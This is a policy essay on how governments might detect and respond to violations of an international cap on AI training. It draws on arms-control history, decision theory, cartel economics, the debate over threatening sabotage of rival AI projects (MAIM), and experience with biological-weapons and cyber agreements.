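Even if investigators establish that the developers trained the oversized model after the cap fell, governments still have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Negotiators were then preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government may cheat even if it expects its rivals to find out, because it may also expect to talk them out of responding or to live with whatever they do.

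Iklé considered the possible consequences of a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the American research institute RAND. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Iklé also doubted that the injured country would keep up sanctions if it had more important business with the violator.

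Restoring the old balance is a weak deterrent. If the Soviet Union tests in secret and the United States responds by testing too, the Soviet Union is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, and it is ahead if nobody notices. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A stronger penalty has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Such a penalty also burdens the injured country, which has to spend more on its military and faces a greater risk of an arms race.

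Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built many more tools for dealing with violations, including standing commissions and targeted sanctions. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to a deal in the 1990s. But treaties with many members had created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The yellow rain affair had also made allies suspicious of American evidence, and Roberts added that some must have found it more convenient to dispute it than to join in penalties.

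### A rule for acting on uncertain evidence

Governments will usually have to decide while they are still unsure whether anyone has cheated. A standard rule from decision theory tells them when to act. Let p be the probability of a violation, L the loss that a response averts if the violation is real, and C the cost of responding to an innocent party. Responding is worthwhile if the expected benefit, pL, is greater than the expected cost, (1 − p)C. Rearranged, this becomes

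p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a government responds by leaving the agreement and restarting its suspended AI programme. If this causes a loss of 50 when the suspicion is wrong and averts a loss of 100 when it is right, the government should leave only if the probability of a violation is above 50/150, or one third. In the earlier Bayesian example, one suspicious indicator raised the estimate to 31 percent and a second raised it to 64 percent. The government should therefore stay after the first indicator and leave after the second.

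An extra inspection might cause a loss of only 2 if the suspicion is wrong. It is then justified when the probability of a violation is above 2/102, or about 2 percent, so the government should have asked for an inspection at the start, when its estimate was 10 percent.

| Step | Cost if the suspicion is wrong (C) | Loss averted if it is right (L) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspection | 2 | 100 | 2% |
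| Suspending chip deliveries | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Restarting a suspended programme | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Missile strike on a data centre | 900 | 100 | 90% |

These invented figures favour a graduated response, in which governments take steps with small downsides on weak evidence and use the results to decide whether to take steps with larger ones. The table slightly overstates the value of the milder steps because it assumes that each would avert the whole loss. An inspection helps only if it finds the violation and the government then acts. If there is an even chance that both happen, L falls to 50, but the level of suspicion needed to justify an inspection rises only to about 4 percent. Repeated inspections pose a bigger problem, because inspecting at every 4 percent suspicion would expose so many secrets that C would soon be much more than 2.

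### When there is no time to check first

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a violation. If restarting its programme is worth 100 when there has been a violation and −50 when there hasn't, restarting immediately has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. If the government first carries out an inspection that always reveals the truth, and restarts only if it finds a violation, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 2 = 38.8, where 2 is the loss from inspecting when there has been no violation. This assumes that nothing else happens during the inspection, but a violator can use that time to finish.

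Let w be the chance that the violator finishes its system during the inspection, when it is too late for a response to avert any loss. The value of inspecting first then falls to 40(1 − w) − 1.2, which is still better than acting immediately if w is below 72 percent. If the government already puts the chance of a violation at 64 percent, w has to be below 27 percent. If the loss at stake is 1,000 instead of 100, a government that is 40 percent sure does better by inspecting first only if w is below about 7 percent.

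Graduated steps suit slow violations with moderate stakes, but they work badly against a short training run, which can finish before inspectors get access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can delay a challenge inspection for about five days, including the notice period, while 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days.

Late discovery creates the opposite problem. If the forbidden model has existed for years, a response may prevent very little. With C at 50 and L down to 10, the government should respond only if it is more than 83 percent sure. A government that always followed this rule would not respond to most old violations, and a rival that knew this would only have to stay hidden until the work was done. The rule applies to one case at a time, and it includes the effect on future cheating only if the government adds that effect to L.

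### Penalties when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain how the threat of a penalty can deter cheating even when the evidence is poor. They study a cartel of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price may mean either that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less.

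The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm goes back to producing as much as it would without a cartel. This price war lasts for a fixed period, and then they all cut production again. A firm that secretly produces a little extra earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel sets its terms so that the added risk cancels out the gain, and no firm cheats.

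Since no firm cheats, every price war follows a fall in demand, and all the firms can work this out. They have to fight it anyway, because if they excused low prices whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, extra production would carry no risk and firms would start cheating.

In one example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. The price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them as a sign that it was failing.

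The same logic applies to the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its yearly payoffs of 3 for restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 for racing. Let d be the chance that a year of cheating sets off an alarm, and a the chance that a year of compliance does. After any alarm, both sides race for T years and then resume restraint. Cheating doesn't pay if

1 − δ ≤ δ(d − 2a)(1 − δᵀ)

When δ is 0.9 and the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each year, the shortest penalty that deters cheating depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring.

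| Chance that cheating sets off an alarm (d) | Shortest race that deters it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3 years |
| 30% | 8 years |
| 20% | Even a permanent race is not enough |

With these payoffs, no penalty deters cheating unless cheating is more than twice as likely as compliance to set off the alarm. If monitoring is good enough for a three-year penalty to deter cheating, the parties do much better with that than with a permanent one. They have a false alarm every 20 years on average and spend about 87 percent of the time in mutual restraint. If the first alarm ended the agreement permanently, the agreement would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

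The firms in the cartel all see the same price. This doesn't carry over easily to AI, because a government may be acting on evidence that its rival can't see. The parties could reduce this problem by choosing triggers that both can observe, such as a refused inspection or a gap in the fingerprint record.

Firms can easily end a price war by cutting production again, but a state that has spent three years racing still has the models it trained. A temporary race could therefore leave both sides permanently closer to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Reversible penalties would be safer, such as temporarily suspending chip deliveries or exemptions from the cap.

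### Permanent, limited and delayed responses

Permanent retaliation is less fragile if governments wait for evidence to accumulate. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which players agree to choose among their moves at random in fixed proportions. Each player sees only the others' moves, not the proportions behind them, so a run of selfish moves might be chance. The players keep testing whether the moves fit the agreed proportions, and they stop cooperating for good once the evidence against someone is strong enough. Anti-doping authorities similarly compare an athlete's blood values over several years.

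One version of the test runs continuously. It limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, however long the game lasts, but it is only guaranteed to deter a cheater who deviates in the same way every round. Another version restarts with each block of rounds. It deters cheaters who vary their behaviour, but the risk of a false alarm builds up. If each yearly test had a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years would be 18 percent. An AI agreement would probably need the second version and have to accept its false alarms, because a state could vary its behaviour by edging towards a threshold, or by complying for years and then cheating briefly.

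Testing in blocks also means that governments respond less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that when evidence is noisy and players are very patient, reporting accumulated information less often can increase the scope for cooperation. As with other delays, the benefit disappears if the violator gains a decisive lead before governments respond.

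| Response | After a false alarm | When the violation has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | The agreement ends for good | The accuser only has to show that the violation came after the agreement began |
| Limited retaliation | Both sides lose a few years of restraint | Nobody knows how long the penalty should last, or whether the offence is over |
| Delayed response | There is time to discover the mistake | Nobody knows which period the response should answer, and the violator gains time |

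Delayed responses depend most on dated evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues note that undated evidence would be especially hard to interpret if the players' expected behaviour changed over time. This is another reason to prefer a fixed cap to one that falls every year.

The right length for a limited retaliation depends on how long the cheating lasted, so the parties need to know when it began. In the prisoner's dilemma, each year of undetected cheating adds 2 to the cheater's payoff, and each year of racing afterwards lowers its payoff by 2. If a hidden project has an even chance of ever being discovered, the penalty has to last about two years for every year of cheating, ignoring discounting. When investigators know only that the work began between one and five years ago, the right penalty could be anywhere from two to ten years.

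An agreement could settle this in advance by presuming that the violation began on the earliest date that fits the evidence, unless the accused state can produce dated records showing a later start. States would then have a reason to keep such records. The presumption would be harsh on a state whose records contain unrelated military secrets, so the parties would also need a way to check dates without reading the contents, such as the fingerprints described earlier.

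### The case for threatening sabotage

All these penalties come after the offence, so they may not deter a state that expects its violation to win the contest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals can deter such a state by threatening to wreck its project before it succeeds. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

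According to one argument, a state that is behind in AI development has reason to stop the leader's project even without knowing whether the leader could control a superintelligence. If the leader builds one and controls it, the other state survives only if the leader lets it. If the leader loses control, everyone may die. The leader can foresee that its rivals will probably destroy such a project, so it has less reason to start one.

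Rivals could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

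Defending against all of this would be difficult. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so covert sabotage is hard to recognise and easier for both governments to keep quiet about.

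MAIM requires less trust and information than the other responses. It doesn't depend on a treaty, and a saboteur doesn't have to know when the forbidden work began or who cheated first. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the situation between the great powers. They consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

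But the same threat could support a restraint agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they have a reliable way to detect violations and stop them. To prevent accidents, the original proposal would also have the two sides make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

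### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows that the project exists and how far it has got. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it will, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost comparatively little to develop.
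- A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to notice and respond.
- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, since an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal the rival's methods.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed violations. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is pursuing superintelligence, or it might miss a real attempt. Each side also knows that the other may attack on suspicion alone, which gives both a reason to attack first.

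Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put months to years, not days, between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They also say that intelligence agencies already spy when much less is at stake. They argue that leading developers depend on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, but they don't separately answer the points about algorithms and scattered sites.

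The general reply is convincing only if states would attack anyway. If they wouldn't, a policy of MAIM could lead a state to attack over a misreading that would otherwise have caused only alarm. The action rule shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a mistaken missile strike does 900 units of harm, and a government believes that letting its rival win would do 10,000. It should attack once it is about 8 percent sure of a violation. About eleven of every twelve projects it attacked at that level of suspicion would not be violations.

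Nuclear weapons gave clearer signals than AI does. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts no comparable signal when someone first builds superintelligence. METR's inconclusive review of AI research at Anthropic supports that view.

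### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of his doubts directly in their essay, which also contains material for a reply to the rest.

| Condition | Abecassis's doubt | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
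|---|---|---|
| A state can't reach the danger without crossing the line | Fully automated AI research is the last possible moment to react | It would probably take months or years, and states could agree on earlier lines |
| Rivals can see the crossing | Progress is gradual, and even developers can't predict it | Inspections would make more precise lines possible |
| The line is clear | The proposal doesn't define it precisely | A huge fleet of AIs doing research alone is clear enough, and some ambiguity can deter |
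| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage delays a project but may not stop it | Laboratories are poorly protected, and their chip supply is fragile |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Open attacks could lead to war | Small early attacks show that a state is serious |
| The penalty outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance | A state that ignores the warnings justifies harsher measures |
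| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders gamble | States are unlikely to seek dominance at all costs if they expect a strong response |

Abecassis also considers the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary spying and develop into inspections later. That could work against a large, conspicuous project, but it would be less useful against small hidden clusters that spies are likely to miss.

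Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that ambiguous threats deter, because rivals may have had other reasons not to try. The cases also differ because a cyberattack on the grid is a single event, while a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually.

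The damage sabotage can do is easier to investigate. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, though more slowly. Abecassis therefore favours lines that states cross much earlier, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Those lines are also easier to observe, but they would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

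Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, doubt that the threat is credible at all. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), published within weeks of the proposal, they argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that if each side stood ready to attack at an unclear sign of danger, a misunderstanding could start one. Mazarr restates the critique's main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

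Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on. Iklé made the same point about measures that only restore the old balance. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to a government, dominance is worth 9, and running a forbidden project subtracts 1. If sabotage works nine times out of ten and puts the government back where it was, cheating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 − 1 = 2.6. That is less than the 3 from restraint, so the threat of sabotage deters cheating. If sabotage works only eight times out of ten, cheating is worth 3.2, and the threat no longer deters it.

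Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race despite the threat of sabotage, but they think the threat would still be useful. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose slower, safer methods that are less likely to provoke an attack. They answer the charge that such threats are aggressive by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage works by disabling the project and so can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

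Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This might reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would fit badly with a restraint agreement because hidden and dispersed data centres are harder for monitors to find.

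### Disputes about facts and judgments of risk

Part of this argument is factual, and researchers can study how quickly AI is taking over AI research, how many data centres a cyberattack could disable and how long repairs would take. War games and past sabotage provide some evidence, though nobody can be sure how fast fully automated research would go until someone tries it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gains a sudden advantage. If that is right, states have much less reason to attack, and the problem MAIM is meant to solve may never arise.

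Whether governments would carry out such attacks is also a question of fact, although a harder one to study. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks it into three parts, using China as the state that is behind. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China's attacks would delay American development by at least six months at 60 percent. If they did, Delaney gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, which is far from the default that Hendrycks and colleagues describe but too high for either government to ignore.

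Better intelligence can't settle how much risk of war a government should accept to prevent a rival's dominance. In the missile strike example, the loss from a mistaken strike is 900. An official who puts the loss from a rival's victory at 10,000 would order the strike once the chance of a violation reached 8 percent, while one who puts it at 1,000 would wait for 47 percent. If both read the same report and agreed that the chance was 20 percent, the first would favor the strike and the second would oppose it.

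Delaney identifies other judgments behind such numbers, including how bad a nuclear war would be and how much worse it would be for one country to dominate the future than for the powers to share it. Someone who thinks developers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war would be the greater catastrophe will not. These positions lead to opposite advice about data centres, which MAIM's supporters want to leave exposed and its opponents want to protect. In either case, Delaney recommends more research on verification, which would give governments an alternative to racing and sabotage.

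## Deciding whether to agree without reliable detection

Verification research will take years, and governments may have to decide sooner. They could wait for better instruments, or they could promise restraint now, knowing that they probably wouldn't notice if a rival broke its promise. An honest government that signs may end up worse off than if it had refused. But refusing every promise it couldn't check would also mean refusing the Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined even though it has no inspectors.

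### Why sceptics would refuse

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that American negotiators wrongly assume their rivals want the same stability they do. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, believes that China and Russia are arming to change the international order, so they have no interest in limits that would preserve it and would sign only to gain an advantage. On this account, Soviet leaders counted on the United States to keep its promises while they broke their own. American officials expected the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to reduce Soviet demand for new missiles, but the biggest Soviet build-up of missiles aimed at military targets came afterwards. Trachtenberg also cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when countries need it least.

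This argument is against arms control in general, and some of the treaties it covers had far better monitoring than an AI agreement could have today. It is stronger for promises that nobody can check. A government that answers to courts, a free press and an opposition will struggle to run a large secret project in breach of its word, because someone is likely to talk. A more secretive government can cheat for longer, and it gains more with every year that its rival holds back.

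The promise can also make the honest side careless. According to the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), a study from Trachtenberg's institute, the public and unwary officials hear exaggerated claims about what agreements achieve. People who believe a ban has solved the problem may stop paying for the spies and standby research they would need if it failed.

### What an unchecked promise can still do

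The sceptics assume that each government would prefer to build whether or not its rival does. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where building alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 3, a race 1, and holding back while the rival builds 0. But a government may believe that superintelligence would be dangerous even for the country that built it. If this belief lowers the value of building alone to 2 for each government, and the other payoffs stay the same, each prefers to hold back if the other does.

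If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. A promise could therefore be enough if it raises each government's estimate of p from 40 to 60 percent, because both would then hold back and neither would have a reason to cheat.

The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this kind of reasoning in 1990. A government that has already decided to build still wants its rival to hold back, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest government, so the rival learns nothing from it. A promise is easier to believe if the government gives something up to make it, for instance by closing laboratories or passing a law that its successors would have to repeal in public.

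A promise also matters if a violation comes to light. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that cheating often hasn't ended cooperation. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defences, but the treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was still open. Syria's chemical attacks didn't lead many other states to use such weapons. Egel and Vaynman add that negotiators don't have to trust a rival, as long as they can see that the rival benefits from the deal too.

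The Krasnoyarsk radar also shows how a promise can help a project's opponents at home. In 1989, the year the Soviet government agreed to tear the radar down, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the parliament in Moscow that it violated the treaty. The treaty gave Shevardnadze, a reformer, an argument against his own country's armed forces. The American lawyers who objected to the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomblet could also cite a treaty. Without one, officials can argue that a project is unwise, but not that it breaks their country's promise.

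But the radar was so large that Shevardnadze compared it to the pyramids, and American satellites had photographed it in 1983. The other violations that Egel and Vaynman discuss were also discovered. Their examples are good evidence that cooperation can survive cheating, but they don't show what happens when a violation is never found.

### How many agreements have no oversight

Governments often make promises without arranging for anyone to check them. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states are doing. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no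 oversight and contains the most agreements, nearly 40 percent of the total.

The figure is rough. It comes from a two-day event in April 2026 where about 60 professionals, researchers and students worked with the centre's data. The article's heading refers to 40 percent of regulated weapons, but the figure is a share of agreements, so a pact covering a few lakes counts as much as a worldwide ban. The article also lists the SALT agreements as independently inspected, although each side used its own satellites to check compliance. An agreement without oversight can still be easy to check. In 1817, Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where people on shore could count them.

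Wan and colleagues counted what agreements provide for and didn't measure whether states obeyed them, so their figure is evidence only that governments are willing to sign agreements without oversight. Wan and colleagues themselves consider such agreements fragile.

They also found that a government that insists on verification may wait a long time. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START, one of the few later ones, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states go ahead without the others, as they did with the treaty banning cluster munitions. That treaty has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues believe the ban has still damaged the reputations of countries that use these weapons,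 though they don't measure the damage. The approach suits advanced AI less well, because only a few countries could build the most dangerous systems, and a treaty without those countries would restrain almost nobody.

### The American decision to give up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. No treaty yet banned possessing these weapons. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return, and Nixon didn't ask for inspections. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stockpile.

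Nixon's advisers had concluded that germ weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. They are also cheap, so if a superpower perfected them, poorer countries might copy its work and gain destructive power they couldn't otherwise afford. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people across a very large area, so the case against the weapons wasn't simply that they didn't work.

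James Lewis of CEPA, an American research institute, similarly argues today that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. He writes that only two terrorist attacks have used them. He overlooks the plague that Japanese forces spread in China in the 1940s, but few armies have relied on such weapons since.

The American promise fits the defenders' case well. American leaders preferred to do without germ weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so they didn't need to trust it. Their announcement also gave others a standard to hold them to. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had ignored Nixon's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The agency had to explain the violation in public hearings.

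The promise did not persuade the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its own secret programme. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans were hiding their programme, even though the United States was visibly destroying weapons and dismissing scientists. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. According to the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, it had fed Soviet intelligence false reports that secret American work on germ weapons was continuing. An inspection system might have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet leaders that the United States was telling the truth.

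The sceptics are therefore right that the United States kept its promise while the Soviet Union cheated. But the cheating did little harm to the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and kept researching defences. A sceptic could reply that the United States was lucky, since the Soviet programme was preparing germs for a war that never happened.

### Who the United States thinks is cheating now

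The United States publishes a yearly report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. In the edition covering 2024, the State Department (2025) finds that two members of the Biological Weapons Convention are violating it and expresses concern about two more.

| Country | Finding | What remains hidden or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is in violation | Its military laboratories are closed to outsiders, and its yearly declarations report nothing new |
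| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is in violation | It has filed no declaration since 1990, when it said it had nothing to report |
| Iran | Concern that it still intends to do offensive research | Whether its leaders have ordered scientists to keep the option open |
| China | Concern about military research on toxins | Whether it ever dismantled its old programme |

The State Department believes that China's old programme ran from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if those dates are right, it violated its terms for several years. About four decades later, American officials still can't tell whether it has stopped.

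Nobody verifies the yearly declarations that members are supposed to file, but an accuser can still point to what they omit. The State Department notes that China's declarations have never mentioned two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department believes China once produced germ weapons.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the first report, from 1984, accused the Soviet Union of both a germ weapons programme and toxin attacks. The germ weapons charge was accurate, but the toxin charge, about yellow rain, is doubtful.

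Russia makes accusations too. In May 2026, its Investigative Committee said it had evidence that the US Defense Department had paid for germ weapons work in Ukraine, according to an Indian newspaper report collected in CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News* (2026). The United States has long denied such charges. When Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate them in 2022, only China voted with it. Both governments can accuse each other of violating the convention, but it gives them no way to settle the dispute.

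This mutual suspicion may keep the programmes going. According to the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), rival states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they think the United States and its allies have them too. If so, an unverified ban can fail even among states that would rather not have the weapons.

The rule against using such weapons seems to have held better than the ban on developing them, but only for large attacks. ODNI reports that Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022, and that some states exploit a perceived tolerance for small-scale use. It still expects Russia to avoid large-scale chemical, biological or nuclear attacks unless the war changes significantly. An AI restraint agreement would cover development, which is much easier to hide than a large attack.

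The Biological Weapons Convention has had two violators among 186 members, but this is weak evidence that the United States and China would keep an agreement, because most of those members never had much reason to want biological weapons. The two superpowers are a more relevant comparison, and one of them, the Soviet Union, was already cheating when the convention took effect in 1975. Still, two countries are too few to show how likely cheating would be.

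### Voluntary rules for cyberspace

Governments took a similar approach to hacking. In July 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online in peacetime. For example, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or let people on its territory launch such attacks. That December, the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow the norms.

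A working group open to every member later took over the discussions. In July 2025, the group agreed to move them to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. The forum works by consensus and can't investigate anyone.

The norms have been more useful for assigning blame than for preventing attacks. In the week that the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack almost five years later, and Russia denied responsibility. But when the European Union protested in July 2021 about hacking from Chinese territory, it could cite rules that China had accepted, although China rejected the charge.

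It isn't always clear when a state has broken these rules. ODNI reports that China and Russia are both gaining access to networks so that they can attack later. A hacker hidden in a power company's computers has not yet damaged anything, so a government can prepare a large violation while claiming to respect the norm.

### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They could still spy for national security. Whether a theft broke the promise therefore depended on its purpose, and purpose also separates permitted from prohibited work under the Biological Weapons Convention. An investigator may find that someone has copied the plans for a jet engine but not learn whether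 the plans went to an air force or a manufacturer.

The security company CrowdStrike detected an intrusion by hackers linked to the Chinese government the next day. Over the first three weeks, it saw them target seven American technology and drug companies. But the longer trend looked encouraging. In June 2016, another security company, FireEye, published a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. It counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 and found that they had become about 90 percent less frequent over the previous two years.

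Xi's promise can't have started the fall in Chinese hacking, which had begun more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it threatened sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, which may have stopped some officers from stealing secrets for private gain. Either American pressure or Xi's campaigns within China would explain a fall that began before the promise and continued after it.

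Some of the decline may not have been real, because hackers are harder to detect when they become more skilled and choose fewer targets. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The indictment describes a campaign that began in about 2014 and broke into firms that manage other companies' computers, which could give the hackers access to many victims at once. Investigators counting separate break-ins may have missed much of this theft.

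By then the United States had concluded that China was no longer keeping its promise. A senior official at the National Security Agency said so publicly in November 2018, during a trade war between the two countries. China denied this. The promise probably helped for a while by giving Xi a dignified way to order something that American pressure had already made attractive, but it didn't last once relations got worse.

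### Judging a pattern instead of an incident

FireEye looked at hundreds of break-ins over several years, so it could draw useful conclusions about the Chinese state without proving who ordered any particular one. The parties to an agreement could judge compliance in the same way.

Suppose a rival government has promised not to hack companies. If it cheats, its hackers steal from 80 companies a year, and investigators discover one theft in ten. Whether or not it cheats, investigators also wrongly blame it for about 4 thefts a year by ordinary criminals. They will therefore count about 4 thefts a year if the government complies and 12 if it cheats. They can't tell which is true from any single theft. But if they allege a violation only when they count at least 8 thefts in a year, they will wrongly accuse a compliant government about 5 percent of the time and catch a cheating one about 91 percent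 of the time. If they wait two years and require at least 15 thefts, those rates become about 2 and 98 percent.

These figures assume that thefts are detected independently and at a steady rate. If the hackers steal as much as before but get better at avoiding detection, so that only one theft in forty is detected, the expected count falls from 12 to 6. The one-year test would then catch the cheating only 26 percent of the time. A fall in detected thefts could mean either that the government had stopped or that its hackers had improved, and investigators faced this problem after 2015.

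This method suits repeated theft because the victim has time to wait. Losing some trade secrets each month hurts a country, but it can survive two years of losses while it gathers evidence, and it still benefits if the thefts then stop. If the violation is a single irreversible step, the country can't build up evidence over time or benefit from stopping later violations, because monitors who miss one forbidden training run may never get a second one to catch.

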